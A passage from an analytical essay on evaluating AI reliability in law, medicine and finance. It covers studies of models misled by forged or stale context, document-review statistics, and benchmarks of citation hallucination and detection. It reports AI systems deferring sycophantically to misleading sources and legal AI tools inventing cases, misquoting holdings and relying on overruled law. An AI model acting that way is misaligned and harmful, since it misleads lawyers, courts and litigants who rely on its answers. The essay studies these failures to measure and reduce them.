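| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 | 86.9 | 89.7 | 18.8 |

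Valid context raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 70.5% to 97.5% in law, but only from 86.9% to 89.7% in medicine. With misleading context, GPT-OSS 120B scored 13.4% in law and 54.8% in medicine. Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models depend on the documents they receive much more in law than in medicine, and don't examine them critically enough. They describe this as a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with whatever it is given, and say that larger models are worse in this respect.

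The conclusion about misleading context depends mainly on the two GPT-OSS models. The four smaller models all scored lower in medicine than in law when the context was misleading, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did very badly in both. Compared with answering from memory, five of the seven models lost more points in medicine than in law. Llama-3.1 8B lost about 15 points in law and 51 in medicine. This comparison is a little unfair to medicine, because the models had more medical knowledge to lose, but it doesn't show that law is the more fragile field. Random guessing would score 25%, so most of these models were following the altered text to a wrong option in both fields.

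Both GPT-OSS models come from OpenAI, and their resistance in medicine may owe more to how OpenAI trained them than to the nature of medicine. In a further experiment on one of these models, GPT-OSS 20B, the researchers increased the altered share of the context from 20% to 100%. Accuracy fell from 35.7% to 14.8% in law and from 65.2% to 50.5% in medicine. These results are weaker evidence of a difference between the fields than they appear, because the model's training may also have affected them.

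The evidence on whether larger models are harder to mislead is also mixed. With misleading legal context, the larger Qwen model did slightly better than the smaller one, and the two GPT-OSS models differed by 0.3 points, although one has six times as many parameters. In medicine, GPT-OSS 120B was much harder to mislead than Llama-3.1 8B, scoring 54.8% compared with 11.9%.

### The citation sycophancy index

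Molfetta and colleagues support the claim about size with an index. Write KR for a model's accuracy from memory, KG for its accuracy with valid context and KC for its accuracy with misleading context, each as a fraction of 1. The citation sycophancy index is

CSI = 1 − (KG − KC) / (1 − KC).

The researchers read a low value as a sign that the model defers too readily to misleading sources. Putting everything over the same denominator gives a simpler expression:

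CSI = (1 − KG) / (1 − KC).

So the index is the error rate with valid context divided by the error rate with misleading context. It falls when a model becomes easier to mislead, as it should, but it also falls when a model gets better at using valid sources.

GPT-OSS 120B has an index of 0.075 / 0.866, or 8.7%, in law and 0.136 / 0.452, or 30.1%, in medicine. A weaker model that fell for misleading legal context just as often, but answered only 70% of questions correctly when given the genuine acts, would have an index of 0.300 / 0.866, or 34.6%, in law. It would appear four times as resistant to bad sources as GPT-OSS 120B, although it would differ only in making more mistakes with good ones.

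The same effect accounts for about half of the real gap between the fields. The medical figure is roughly 3.5 times the legal one. A factor of 1.9 comes from the model's greater resistance to misleading context in medicine, and a factor of 1.8 comes from its making more mistakes there when the context was valid. The effect is even larger for the claim about model size. In law, the index falls by a factor of 5.4, from 46.9% for Llama-3.1 8B to 8.7% for GPT-OSS 120B. A factor of 4.3 comes from the larger model's better use of valid context, and only 1.3 comes from its worse performance with misleading context.

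Another index in the paper measures how far misleading context displaces what a model already knows. It simplifies in the same way, to (1 − KR) / (1 − KC), and a low value is again bad. GPT-OSS 120B gets about 43% in law and 35% in medicine, so by this index medicine is the more fragile field, even though this model resisted misleading medical context best. Its medical score is lower because it knew more medicine to begin with, so the raw accuracies are a safer guide than either index.

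### Unequal conditions

Even the raw accuracies come from two different tests. The legal questions were about the two acts given to the models, so the valid context more or less contained the answers. In medicine, the valid context consisted of passages that a language model had generated for existing exam questions. The researchers chose these passages because earlier work had found them more useful than passages retrieved from medical databases, but the questions were not based on them. We would expect this design to produce a large gain in law and a small one in medicine, regardless of how the fields themselves differ.

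The instructions also differed. Those in law told the models to analyse how one act affects the other and to pay close attention to particular articles, while those in medicine warned more bluntly that the context might be partly incorrect and irrelevant. The alterations were not matched in strength either. Those in law kept more of the original vocabulary but rearranged the text more, and neither measure captures how strongly a passage pushes the reader towards the wrong option.

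All seven models are now well behind the best available. The researchers also ran the GPT-OSS models at low reasoning effort and limited Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning to match. More time to reason might help with this task, which was to notice an inconsistency in a document.

Molfetta and colleagues' own figures cast doubt on their claim that current models lack the temporal logic to tell whether a provision is still in force. They cite Llama-3.1 8B's score of 62.1% on implicit repeals with valid context, but Llama scored the same on explicit repeals, so the repeals being implicit did not lower its score. GPT-OSS 120B scored 92.5% on implicit repeals and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 98.8%, and each did better on these than on acts that only supplement another.

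### When the altered text would be the law

One question in the legal half of the experiment shows what "misleading" means there. The question is which rules governed catches of saithe and herring on 30 December 1983. A new regulation had replaced the earlier rules for saithe but left herring under a different regulation. The altered version adds "UNIFORM" to the title and a clause applying the regulation to all fishing voyages completed after publication, and the provisions on herring are no longer where a reader would look for them. A model that reads this text carefully will probably answer that one regulation governs both fish, which the test counts as wrong.

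But if the Council of the European Communities had really enacted the altered text, that answer would arguably have been right. Legislation creates the rules it contains, so the only way to detect a forged regulation is to compare it with the genuine one. In the experiment, the models could compare the forgery only with their memory of a fisheries regulation from 1983. A false passage about a disease, by contrast, conflicts with facts that a model may have learned from thousands of other sources. MedQA questions also contain the patient's details, which the researchers did not alter.

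The experiment does show that legal answers depend more heavily on having an authentic text than answers in the other fields do, so it is dangerous for a model to trust whatever document it is given. Legal answers are still not hard to verify, because anyone can compare a quoted EU act with the copy on EUR-Lex.

That comparison would not catch a genuine document that no longer applies. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* describes a study by Ahmed and others, *Stale-Document Poisoning*, in which outdated documents led models to change answers they had previously got right. Larger models did better if the material stated explicitly when the old evidence stopped applying. The study supports the opposing view better than the forged regulations do, because a search system will return superseded law far more often than a forgery. It also suggests the same remedy as the German study, attaching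 dates to sources before a model reads them.

### One scoring rule for law, health and business

A fairer comparison would build the questions for each field in the same way. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, come closer to this. Their benchmark, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, began with 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and business. An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources. Models answer from memory, without search or other tools, and the instructions tell them that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. If a model gives *c* correct, *p* partly correct and *i* incorrect answers and declines to answer *a* questions, its score is

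100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*).

A wrong answer therefore cancels a right one, while declining to answer leaves the score unchanged. A model that gets 50 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 30 scores 30. If it had guessed at those 30 and got them all wrong, it would have scored zero.

In November 2025 only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best overall score, 4.8, and also led in law, while GPT-5.1 led in business and Grok 4 in health. Scores have since risen sharply. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first with 67, even though Artificial Analysis has removed questions that had become too easy. The model answers 79% of questions correctly. These figures imply that it gets about 12% wrong and is only partly right or declines to answer on the remaining 9%. So when it doesn't give the correct answer, it still gives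 a wrong one more than half the time.

Artificial Analysis publishes the latest results by field as a coloured chart without figures, in which green marks the best model in each field and red the worst. The colours are scaled separately for each field, so the chart can show which model is best at law but not whether models are better at law than at health. The original paper's list of the leading model in each field doesn't show this either, because a model can lead in law with a low score if all the others do worse.

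Even exact scores for each field would be hard to interpret. Jackson and colleagues tested candidate questions on models from many laboratories and used the results to make the final set difficult. When models know a field well, it takes more searching to find questions they fail, so this selection narrows any initial gap between fields. The rules for writing questions also differ slightly. In most fields a question may not depend on the details of a particular source, but law questions may refer to specific sections and provisions because Jackson and colleagues consider detailed knowledge of the text part of understanding law. A model loses as many points for getting a section number wrong as for getting a drug interaction wrong, although a lawyer would look the number up. Many of the sources also come from the United States, the United Kingdom and other English-speaking countries, which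 limits how much legal variation the questions can cover.

The benchmark suggests how a test designer can handle place, date and rank. One draft question was "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?", meaning how far a party must pay for the indirect consequences of breaking a contract. Many cases in many countries have addressed this. The revised question asked for the 2020 case from the Privy Council, a London court that hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries and territories. Jackson and colleagues considered this version precise enough to have a single answer. No such revision would work for the toy car in Hart's park. The benchmark excludes questions of that kind because each of its questions must have one short, unambiguous answer.

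## The view that the task matters more than the field

Leaving such questions out of a benchmark changes the task it measures, and the third view holds that the task matters more than the field. Williams argues for this view by comparing tasks within law. Researchers have measured how reliably software finds relevant documents in litigation, and courts have accepted the results. Williams finds nothing comparable for research and drafting with generative AI. Williams's explanation does not rely on anything peculiar to law, so it should also apply to medicine and finance.

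### How technology-assisted review works

In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. A large company may hold millions of emails, and paying lawyers to read them all can cost more than the case is worth. In technology-assisted review (TAR), lawyers label only some of the documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software learns from those labels to sort the rest.

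Judge Andrew Peck's opinion in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012) describes the steps. Five women had sued an advertising group and its public relations subsidiary, MSL, for sex discrimination, and MSL had about three million emails to search. Its senior lawyers labelled a random sample of 2,399 documents, and others they found by keyword. The software then scored every document from 0 to 100 for likely relevance. In each of seven further rounds, the lawyers were to check at least 500 documents and correct the software. At the end they were to read another random sample of 2,399 from the documents the software had rejected, to check whether it had missed anything important.

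### Why courts accepted it

Peck approved the plan, which was apparently the first time a court had accepted this kind of review. He gave five reasons: the parties had agreed to use TAR, though they disagreed about how; the volume of email was huge; the alternatives were worse; the method kept costs in proportion to the case; and MSL had promised to show the plaintiffs the documents it used for training, including the irrelevant ones. That April, a more senior judge upheld the ruling, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *US Judge Allows Use Of Computer Software For Assessing Relevancy* (2012).

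To support the claim that the alternatives were worse, Peck relied partly on *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011). The paper used data from a public research exercise in which teams searched 836,165 documents from the collapsed energy company Enron for a mock lawsuit. Across five searches, two teams using technology-assisted review (TAR) found an average of 76.7% of the relevant documents (recall), and 84.7% of the documents they selected were relevant (precision). Law students and professional reviewers working without the software would have achieved an estimated recall of 59.3% and precision of 31.7%, based on samples they had labelled. The difference in precision was highly significant, but the difference in average recall was not. The TAR teams read only 1.9% of the documents on average.

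Cormack had worked on one of the two teams, and the study shows what skilled teams could do, not how any given product performs. But it weakened the assumption that careful human reading is the gold standard. One professional reviewer had marked an email beginning "You owe $80 for fantasy football" as irrelevant to a request about football and gambling. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant documents that reviewers had missed in two of the searches, and judged that the relevance of only 4% was open to reasonable argument. As Peck wrote, the rules "do not require perfection". TAR therefore only had to be at least as good as human review, which courts already accepted.

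### Measuring what the software missed

Suppose lawyers label a random sample of a whole collection and find 400 relevant documents, of which the software had found 320. Its estimated recall is 320/400, or 80%. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 400) ≈ 0.039,

or about 4 percentage points, so the true figure is probably between 76% and 84%.

The 400 in this formula refers only to relevant documents, which may be a small part of the sample. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed a test in which an expert labelled 1,000 documents and found only 73 relevant ones. The software had found 64 of them, a recall of 87.7%, but the 95% interval runs from 77.9% to 94.2%. At that rate of relevance, a team would have to label about 5,500 documents to find 400 relevant ones. At 0.6%, the median in the Enron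 exercise, it would have to label about 67,000. MSL's sample of 2,399 documents was large enough to estimate the share of all emails that were relevant to within two percentage points, but Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, warn that the margin on recall from a sample of that size is several times larger.

One remedy is to sample each pile of documents separately. Judge Jeffrey Gilbert's order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018) requires an expert to read 500 documents that the review accepted, 500 that human reviewers rejected and 2,000 that the software excluded, without knowing which are which. Suppose the software excluded 800,000 documents and the expert finds ten relevant ones among the 2,000. Each represents 400 excluded documents, so the software probably missed about 4,000 relevant ones. If the review found 20,000 relevant documents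 and the human reviewers wrongly rejected another 1,000, estimated recall is 20,000/25,000, or 80%. Two more relevant documents in the expert's sample would lower it to 77.5%. If the expert found none, the software would appear to have missed nothing, a danger of small samples that Webber (2012) describes in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*.

A team can also go wrong by repeatedly checking its estimated recall and stopping as soon as it reaches the target. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, show that this usually leaves true recall below the target. If the target is 50%, for example, a team tracking a random sample of ten relevant documents might stop when the review reaches the fifth. On average, it will have found only about 45% of all the relevant documents, because the ten sampled documents divide the full sequence of relevant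 documents into eleven gaps of equal average length, and the fifth comes after five of them. The simplest correction Lewis and colleagues propose is to continue to the sixth.

### Three properties, and how firmly TAR has them

Williams attributes TAR's success to three properties. The software sorts a closed set of documents, so people can still find anything it misses. People can establish the right answer for a sample at reasonable cost. The legal standard is also a rate, so a measured rate is an appropriate way to judge whether the software meets it.

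TAR clearly has a closed set, but the other two properties hold less clearly. In the data that Cormack and Grossman reanalysed, junior reviewers had rejected 34% of the documents the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those the reviewers had accepted. A recall of 87.7% therefore measures agreement with one expert. That is still good enough to compare two methods if the same expert judges both.

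The standard also depends on which documents a review misses, not only how many. Peck refused to decide in advance how many relevant documents MSL could leave behind, because a single highly relevant one might require more training, while several that added nothing might not matter. Gilbert's order treats a recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but reaching that range is neither necessary nor sufficient, because adequacy also depends on what the review missed.

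The same data suggest that the task matters more than the difference Williams draws between TAR and generative AI. The law firm Redgrave used a generative tool to label 45,004 documents from opioid litigation and reported a recall of 87.7%, compared with 64.4% for an older machine-learning tool. Cormack and Grossman object that junior lawyers had filtered the older tool's results but not the generative tool's. With the filter applied to both, recall was 59.5% for the generative tool and 64% for the older one. Without the filter, the older tool reached 97.2%, though only by selecting about three-quarters of the collection. They could correct the comparison because both tools did the same sorting task and the same expert judged the results. When generative AI sorts a closed set of documents, its performance can be measured as well as that of any other software.

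### Why a brief is different

A brief, the written argument that a lawyer files with a court, has none of these properties. There is no fixed list of the authorities and arguments it might contain. Judging whether it is sound can take as much work as writing it. Courts also do not always judge work by its error rate. A court that would tolerate a document review that missed 5% of the relevant documents may sanction a lawyer for citing one invented case.

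The second difficulty comes mainly from errors of omission, which, unlike errors of commission, a reader cannot find by checking the text against its sources. A brief can cite only real cases, quote them all accurately, and still leave out the decision that controls the result. Williams cites a New York judge who considers such omissions a major problem in AI-generated filings, which sometimes ignore binding decisions of the state's own appeal courts.

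People are poor at judging how much they have missed. Peck describes a 1985 study by David Blair and M. E. Maron in which experienced lawyers and paralegals searched 40,000 documents about a train accident. They believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had found 20%. TAR can also miss documents, but a reviewer can sample the ones it rejected, which *An Uncommon Task* (2022), a history of legal search research, calls the "discard pile". A brief has no such pile. The closest equivalent is a database of judgments, but whether a case belongs in the brief depends on the argument, and the missing item may be an argument that nobody has made yet.

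### Six tasks in three fields

The table applies the three properties to a pair of tasks in each field.

| Field | Task | Is the set closed? | Is the truth cheap to establish on a sample? | Is the standard a rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Finding relevant documents in litigation | Yes | Mostly, though reviewers often disagree | Partly, since what the review missed also counts |
| Law | Drafting a brief | No | No, a lawyer must redo the research | No, one invented case can bring a sanction |
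| Medicine | Screening papers for a systematic review | Yes, the search results | Yes, reviewers read the abstracts | Mostly, though missing one large trial could change the conclusion |
| Medicine | Planning one patient's treatment | No | No, another doctor must reassess the patient | Partly, since doctors accept known complication rates but not an overlooked allergy |
| Finance | Matching a year's invoices to orders | Yes | Yes, a clerk compares two records | Mostly, since auditors tolerate a small error rate but not fraud |
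| Finance | Recommending whether to buy a share | No | No, an analyst must repeat the work, and the later price partly reflects luck | Partly, since investors can judge a long record |

Finding documents in litigation has more in common with screening medical papers than with drafting a brief. Lewis and colleagues treat the first two as applications of the same method. Lawyers searching for documents and researchers screening papers for a systematic review, which summarises all the research on a medical question, both have to find nearly everything relevant in a collection too large to read in full.

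These pairs are extremes, and many tasks fall between them. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied one in which courts check whether a claimant whose opponent did not respond has met the legal requirements to win. The case file is closed and the requirements are fixed in advance, but the reviewer still has to apply legal rules to facts. In a controlled study with 66 law students, an AI assistant that cited its sources reduced errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%. The gains were largest on requirements that involved a lot of searching through documents. So performance can be measured even on a task that requires some legal judgment.

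### Whether statistics apply to a unique document

Williams also makes the stronger claim that statistical methods do not apply to a generated document because it is a single piece of writing and not a sample from a population. This is right if we want to know whether a particular brief is sound. But every email in a TAR collection is unique too, and statistical methods still apply to the collection. A researcher can sample drafting tasks instead of documents, have a model attempt each one, and report how often it fails. Williams's own proposals include shared benchmarks and failure rates for each task, which would be pointless if statistics did not apply at all.

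*Gavel* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) measured omissions in summaries of 100 American cases, mostly civil rights lawsuits. The researchers compared summaries by twelve models with summaries by legal experts, using a 26-item checklist that included the filing date, the parties and the remedies sought. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 55.3% of the checklist details in the experts' summaries (its recall), and 66.6% of the details it gave matched theirs (its precision). Ten of the twelve models had precision at least ten points higher than recall, so omissions were a bigger problem than errors. The models date from 2025 or earlier and newer ones may do better, but the method would work on those too.

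The study also supports Williams on how much work it takes to find omissions, because each expert summary took between one and four hours to write. Software can do part of this work. When Dou and colleagues had models collect the checklist items while going through the documents in pieces, recall was on average 28 points higher than in the best models' summaries. But the checklist works because case summaries, unlike briefs, have predictable contents.

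A failure rate from a benchmark may also not carry over to the next case. Williams notes that the rate holds only for matters similar to the benchmark's in task, scale and document type. Length alone made a difference in *Gavel*, where Gemini 2.5 Pro's checklist score fell by about 10% between the shortest group of cases and the longest, which had about sixteen times as much text. A law firm that relied on the average score would overestimate how well the model performs on the longest cases.

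Grossman and Cormack compare recall to the five-year survival rate for a cancer treatment, which helps a doctor choose a treatment but can't show, at the time, whether it has worked for a particular patient. They argue that even in TAR, recall is for comparing methods and should not be the sole test of whether one review is complete. Still, a TAR team can get at least a rough estimate of recall for each new case by labelling a few thousand documents. To do the same for a brief, a law firm's lawyers would first have to write reference briefs on similar questions.

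Williams suggests dividing the work and using AI only for the parts where somebody has measured its performance and can check the result. The citations in a finished brief are one such part, because they form a closed list and a lawyer can look each one up. But no invented case is acceptable, so the lawyer has to check every citation, not just a sample.

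## How much citation checking catches

Software could do some of the citation checking for a brief. The three views first disagree about whether that would also make the legal reasoning checkable. The tests mostly support the view that it depends on the task, because software catches some kinds of error far more often than others.

### Which check each failure needs

The table matches the known citation failures to the five checks.

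| Failure | Check it fails | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated case | The source exists | A complete database |
| Real citation under another case's name | The source exists | The name that belongs to that citation |
| Wrong quotation or page | It supports the claim | The full text, with page numbers |
| Misgrounding | It supports the claim | Somebody or something to read the source against the claim |
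| Overruled or repealed source | It is still good law here | A citator or a dated statute |
| Wrong jurisdiction or court | It is good law here, with the stated rank | Knowledge of which courts bind which |
| Accepted false premise | Any of the five | A check on the question as well as the answer |

Magesh and colleagues found several of these errors in commercial tools. When they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it named a real case that another judge had decided. It also presented a California rule on vehicle searches as good law, citing *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overruled the rule. Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which no state court can do.

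Some errors come with no citation to check. The Westlaw tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool adds citations after writing the text and leaves out any that Westlaw's citator has flagged. If so, leaving out flagged cases keeps the tool from citing bad law but also hides the fact that the answer relies on it.

### From chatbots to legal research tools

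Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, produced the first systematic figures. They sampled 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of US federal courts and asked four general models about them. The models answered from memory. On questions with a known answer, the share of false answers ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. (Magesh and colleagues later gave the upper figure as 82%, but the paper itself has 88%.)

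The models tended to confirm that any case existed, so they did well when the case was real. They did little better than chance at judging whether two Supreme Court decisions agreed. When the researchers asked what year the Supreme Court overruled a case it had never overruled, the models other than Llama 2 often gave a year. Llama 2 usually rejected false premises, but often by denying that a real case or judge existed.

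Magesh and colleagues then tested tools that retrieve legal documents before answering. They put 202 questions to Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI in March and April 2024, and to Westlaw AI-Assisted Research that May. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of questions and the Westlaw tool on 33%. GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated on 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), an article on a legal research website. The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions, so these are not rates for everyday use.

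A low hallucination rate can also hide unhelpful answers. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers or none to 62% of the questions, and fully accurate answers to only about a fifth. Some hallucinated answers relied on authority that did not apply because it was overruled or came from the wrong court, jurisdiction or statute. This problem contributed to 38% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI, 34% from Ask Practical Law AI and 23% from the Westlaw tool. The opposing view predicts these mistakes, but the Westlaw tool's most common problem was bad reasoning, often from documents that seemed relevant, which occurred in 61% of its hallucinated answers.

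The vendors have since replaced or updated these products. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the study covers neither Lexis's Protégé nor the CoCounsel product that Westlaw released in August 2025. Thomson Reuters said its internal tests showed a lower hallucination rate, but critics note that it has not published those tests. In October 2025, Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, compared legal and general AI with human lawyers on legal research questions. Both kinds of AI equalled or beat the lawyers on accuracy (LawSites, *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*, 2025), but that result doesn't show what kinds of mistakes remain.

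Checking that the cited cases exist would not have caught the problems in a brief discussed in *United States v. Farris*, an April 2026 federal appeals court decision. A lawyer's staff had used CoCounsel to prepare the brief, apparently after August 2025. According to LLRX, the court found that the brief cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments.

General chatbots still invent cases, and the rate has not fallen steadily. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight versions of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or had a different name. The rate fell from around 25% for the GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, the newest version they tested, from late 2025. Newer versions also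 cited more cases per document and cited less famous ones, which are harder to verify.

### Finding errors planted in real briefs

Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI can catch these errors. They collected 245 briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and divided them into short excerpts. They sampled 1,000 of these and planted errors in half. Each altered citation contained only one type of error.

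Liu and colleagues also checked 300 statements of what a case had decided, which AI models had written for Dahl and colleagues' study. Dahl and colleagues had no answer key, so they had asked each model the same question twice and counted only contradictions as errors. That test found no error in 115 of the 300. Liu and colleagues looked up all 300 on Westlaw and found only 42 correct, so asking twice had missed at least 73 errors.

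The full collection has 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 are false. The researchers kept 30% of the excerpts and statements for testing. They built a detector in which a language model can search the web, search within an opinion, and look up citations in CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions. The model marks each citation, quotation and holding as correct, false or undecided in a running record, and it has up to 30 steps per excerpt. GPT-5 did best of the five models tried in this detector. The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8 with similar search tools. The table gives the share of each type of error that the two systems found.

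| Error | How the researchers made it | GPT-5 detector | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | Random volume and page numbers in an invented series of law reports | 100% | 93.5% |
| Wrong case name | The name or citation of a different real case | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | An earlier page of the same opinion | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Wrong quotation | One or two words replaced with synonyms | 95.2% | 71.7% |
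| Misrepresented holding | A changed legal point, or a false statement from the earlier study | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| All errors | | 84.4% | 62.8% |

The GPT-5 detector found the most errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were false. Claude Code missed more errors, but 76.1% of the passages it flagged were false. Without tools, GPT-5 found 58.2% of the errors, and 36.9% of the passages it flagged were false, so access to sources helped it find errors much more than it reduced false alarms.

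More than a third of the misses occurred because the GPT-5 detector used up its 30 steps before it had verified the citation, sometimes after repeating a search that had already failed. A higher step limit would probably help. Wrong page numbers were hard to find because about a fifth of the opinions the detectors retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text.

Some apparent false alarms were correct. The GPT-5 detector found more than ten mistakes that the original lawyers had made, such as citing volume 587 of the Supreme Court's reports instead of volume 567, and the researchers corrected their answer key.

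The test covers only whether a source exists and whether it supports the claim. None of the planted errors involved an overruled case or a court from the wrong jurisdiction, and CourtListener does not record whether a precedent is still good law. The overall score of 84.4% therefore does not measure how well citation checking catches the failures that opponents of law as a test case consider most typical of law.

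### A brief with 40 citations

Suppose a lawyer runs the GPT-5 detector on a brief with 40 citations, two of which are false. One names an invented case and the other misstates a real holding. Based on the test results, the detector will almost certainly flag the invented case and has an 83% chance of flagging the misstated holding.

The number of false alarms takes some working out, because precision depends on how common the errors are. The published percentages imply that the test contained 314 errors and that the detector found 265 of them. With a precision of 40.8%, it must have flagged about

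265 / 0.408 ≈ 650 passages,

of which about 385 were correct. The test contained roughly 1,000 correct citations, so there were about 0.38 false alarms for each one. The 38 correct citations in the lawyer's brief would therefore produce about

38 × 0.38 ≈ 14 false alarms.

The lawyer gets about 16 flags, and at most two of them are right. Precision drops from 41% to about 11% because only one in twenty citations in the brief is false, compared with a quarter in the test. By the same calculation, Claude Code raises about four flags, about two of them false alarms, but has only a 62% chance of catching both errors.

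These figures are rough. A detector can flag two parts of the same citation, and the excerpts in the test typically had only two citations each. Liu and colleagues' longest brief had more than 1,000, and they expect the detectors to be less reliable on documents like that.

The lawyer has to open the source behind each of the 16 flagged citations. The other 24 or so need reading too, because there is a one-in-six chance that the misstated holding is among them. The detector found all 31 invented cases, but that result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 9%. The planted cases were also unusually easy to spot, since a program with a list of real law reports could have rejected all of them. An AI system that invents a case normally places it in a real series, which such a program would not reject.

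So the lawyer still reads all 40 sources, then runs each through a citator and looks for cases the brief left out. The detector mainly helps the lawyer decide where to start. It would save more work for a judge's clerk who has no time to check every filing in full, because reading 16 flagged passages would usually expose both errors.

### When the checker has the opinion

A detector can fail because it doesn't find the right source or because it misreads it. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested only the reading step by giving models the full text of a judgment and asking whether it supported a claim. The test claims imitate explanatory parentheticals, the short notes American lawyers put after a citation to say what the case decided.

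The researchers took examples of these notes from briefs filed in the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court. A language model then used the examples to write 849 supported claims about 85 of the court's decisions from 2024 and 2025. The researchers had a model turn these into claims that the judgment contradicts, for instance by reversing the result, changing a condition or attributing the majority's holding to a dissenting judge. It also produced claims that the judgment does not address, for instance by adding a precedent that the court never cited. Of the 3,396 claims in the benchmark, a quarter are supported, half are contradicted and a quarter are unsupported.

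The best of the seven models, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, classified 97% of the claims correctly, and all but one model reached at least 90%. On average, the models accepted 4.3% of the contradicted claims as supported, but 15.4% of the unsupported ones. The rate for unsupported claims ranged from 3.7% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview to 48.8% for Llama 3.3 70B. Claims with an added precedent were the hardest, with an average of only 72% classified correctly. A model has to go through the whole judgment to establish that something is never mentioned, whereas a contradiction appears in the text.

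The models recognised 97.8% of the supported claims, so false alarms were rare. This is a large improvement on the GPT-5 detector, and the results for two models that took both tests suggest why. Given the judgment, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted about 10% of false claims and GPT-OSS 120B about 9%. The same models missed 40% and 49% of the misrepresented holdings in Liu and colleagues' detector, where they had to find the source themselves. The tests used different sets of errors, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that obtaining the right text is a bigger obstacle than understanding it. That is encouraging for supporters of law as a test case, since better databases can improve access.

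The 97% is probably somewhat too high. The researchers also used Gemini 3 Flash Preview to extract the example claims, and they name no other model as having written the test claims, so the benchmark may favor that model. They describe reviewing by hand only 27 of the finished claims, the ones that at least six models got wrong.

One of those 27 shows how strict the answer key is. The claim describes an appeal from a conviction for leaving the scene of a personal injury accident. The judgment mentions only a violation of section 600(2)(a) of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law, the section that defines that offence. Most models classified the claim as supported, which the benchmark counts as an error because the description does not appear in the judgment. Demir and Canbaz are right that a statement can be legally correct and still lack support in the cited source. But many lawyers would accept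 this claim, since anyone who looked up the section would see that it is accurate. Some of the measured errors are therefore disagreements about what counts as support.

Attributing the majority's holding to a dissent was the hardest kind of contradiction to detect, with an average accuracy of 86%. This error also bears most directly on authority, because a dissent does not bind anyone. The benchmark does not test whether a later court has overruled the judgment, so a model could score 100% and still approve a brief that relied entirely on overruled judgments.

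### Sources behind paywalls

American judgments are in the public domain, but no free service has all of them. The federal courts' system charges by the page, and commercial providers can charge up to $100 for a search. About 10% of the 27,949 citations that Liu and colleagues extracted from the briefs they studied were missing from CourtListener. Most of the missing citations used numbers that Westlaw or Lexis assigns to cases in its own database.

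The test set included 132 correct citations of this kind. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as false, apparently treating absence from the database as proof that a citation was invented. The GPT-5 detector flagged 25%, and Claude Code flagged 11%. Claude Code often searched for the judgment by its content, which can show that a case is real but not that the brief gives the right number.

The opposite error, accepting a false citation, is harder to measure. Liu and colleagues did not plant errors in citations that CourtListener lacked, so their test does not measure how often a detector would accept a false one. Such citations reach the courts. In a 2025 case against Colgate-Palmolive, a lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* under a Westlaw number that belongs to an unrelated case from another state. Anyone with a Westlaw subscription could discover the mismatch in seconds,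 but a litigant without one might have no way to check.

This limit comes from how the United States publishes its law. Canada has a free database, CanLII, with nearly complete coverage of judgments since 2001. An Ontario tribunal has said that confirming whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

### Invented cases in the databases

An invented case can pass an existence check even when the database is complete. When Judge Kevin Castel sanctioned the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* in June 2023, he discussed the invented cases by name and attached one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his opinion, marked with a warning not to cite it. Westlaw and Lexis still imported its full text with the opinion and linked its citations, some of them to other invented cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), by a librarian who contacted both companies, reports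 that within days they had replaced the text with an image and added a disclaimer.

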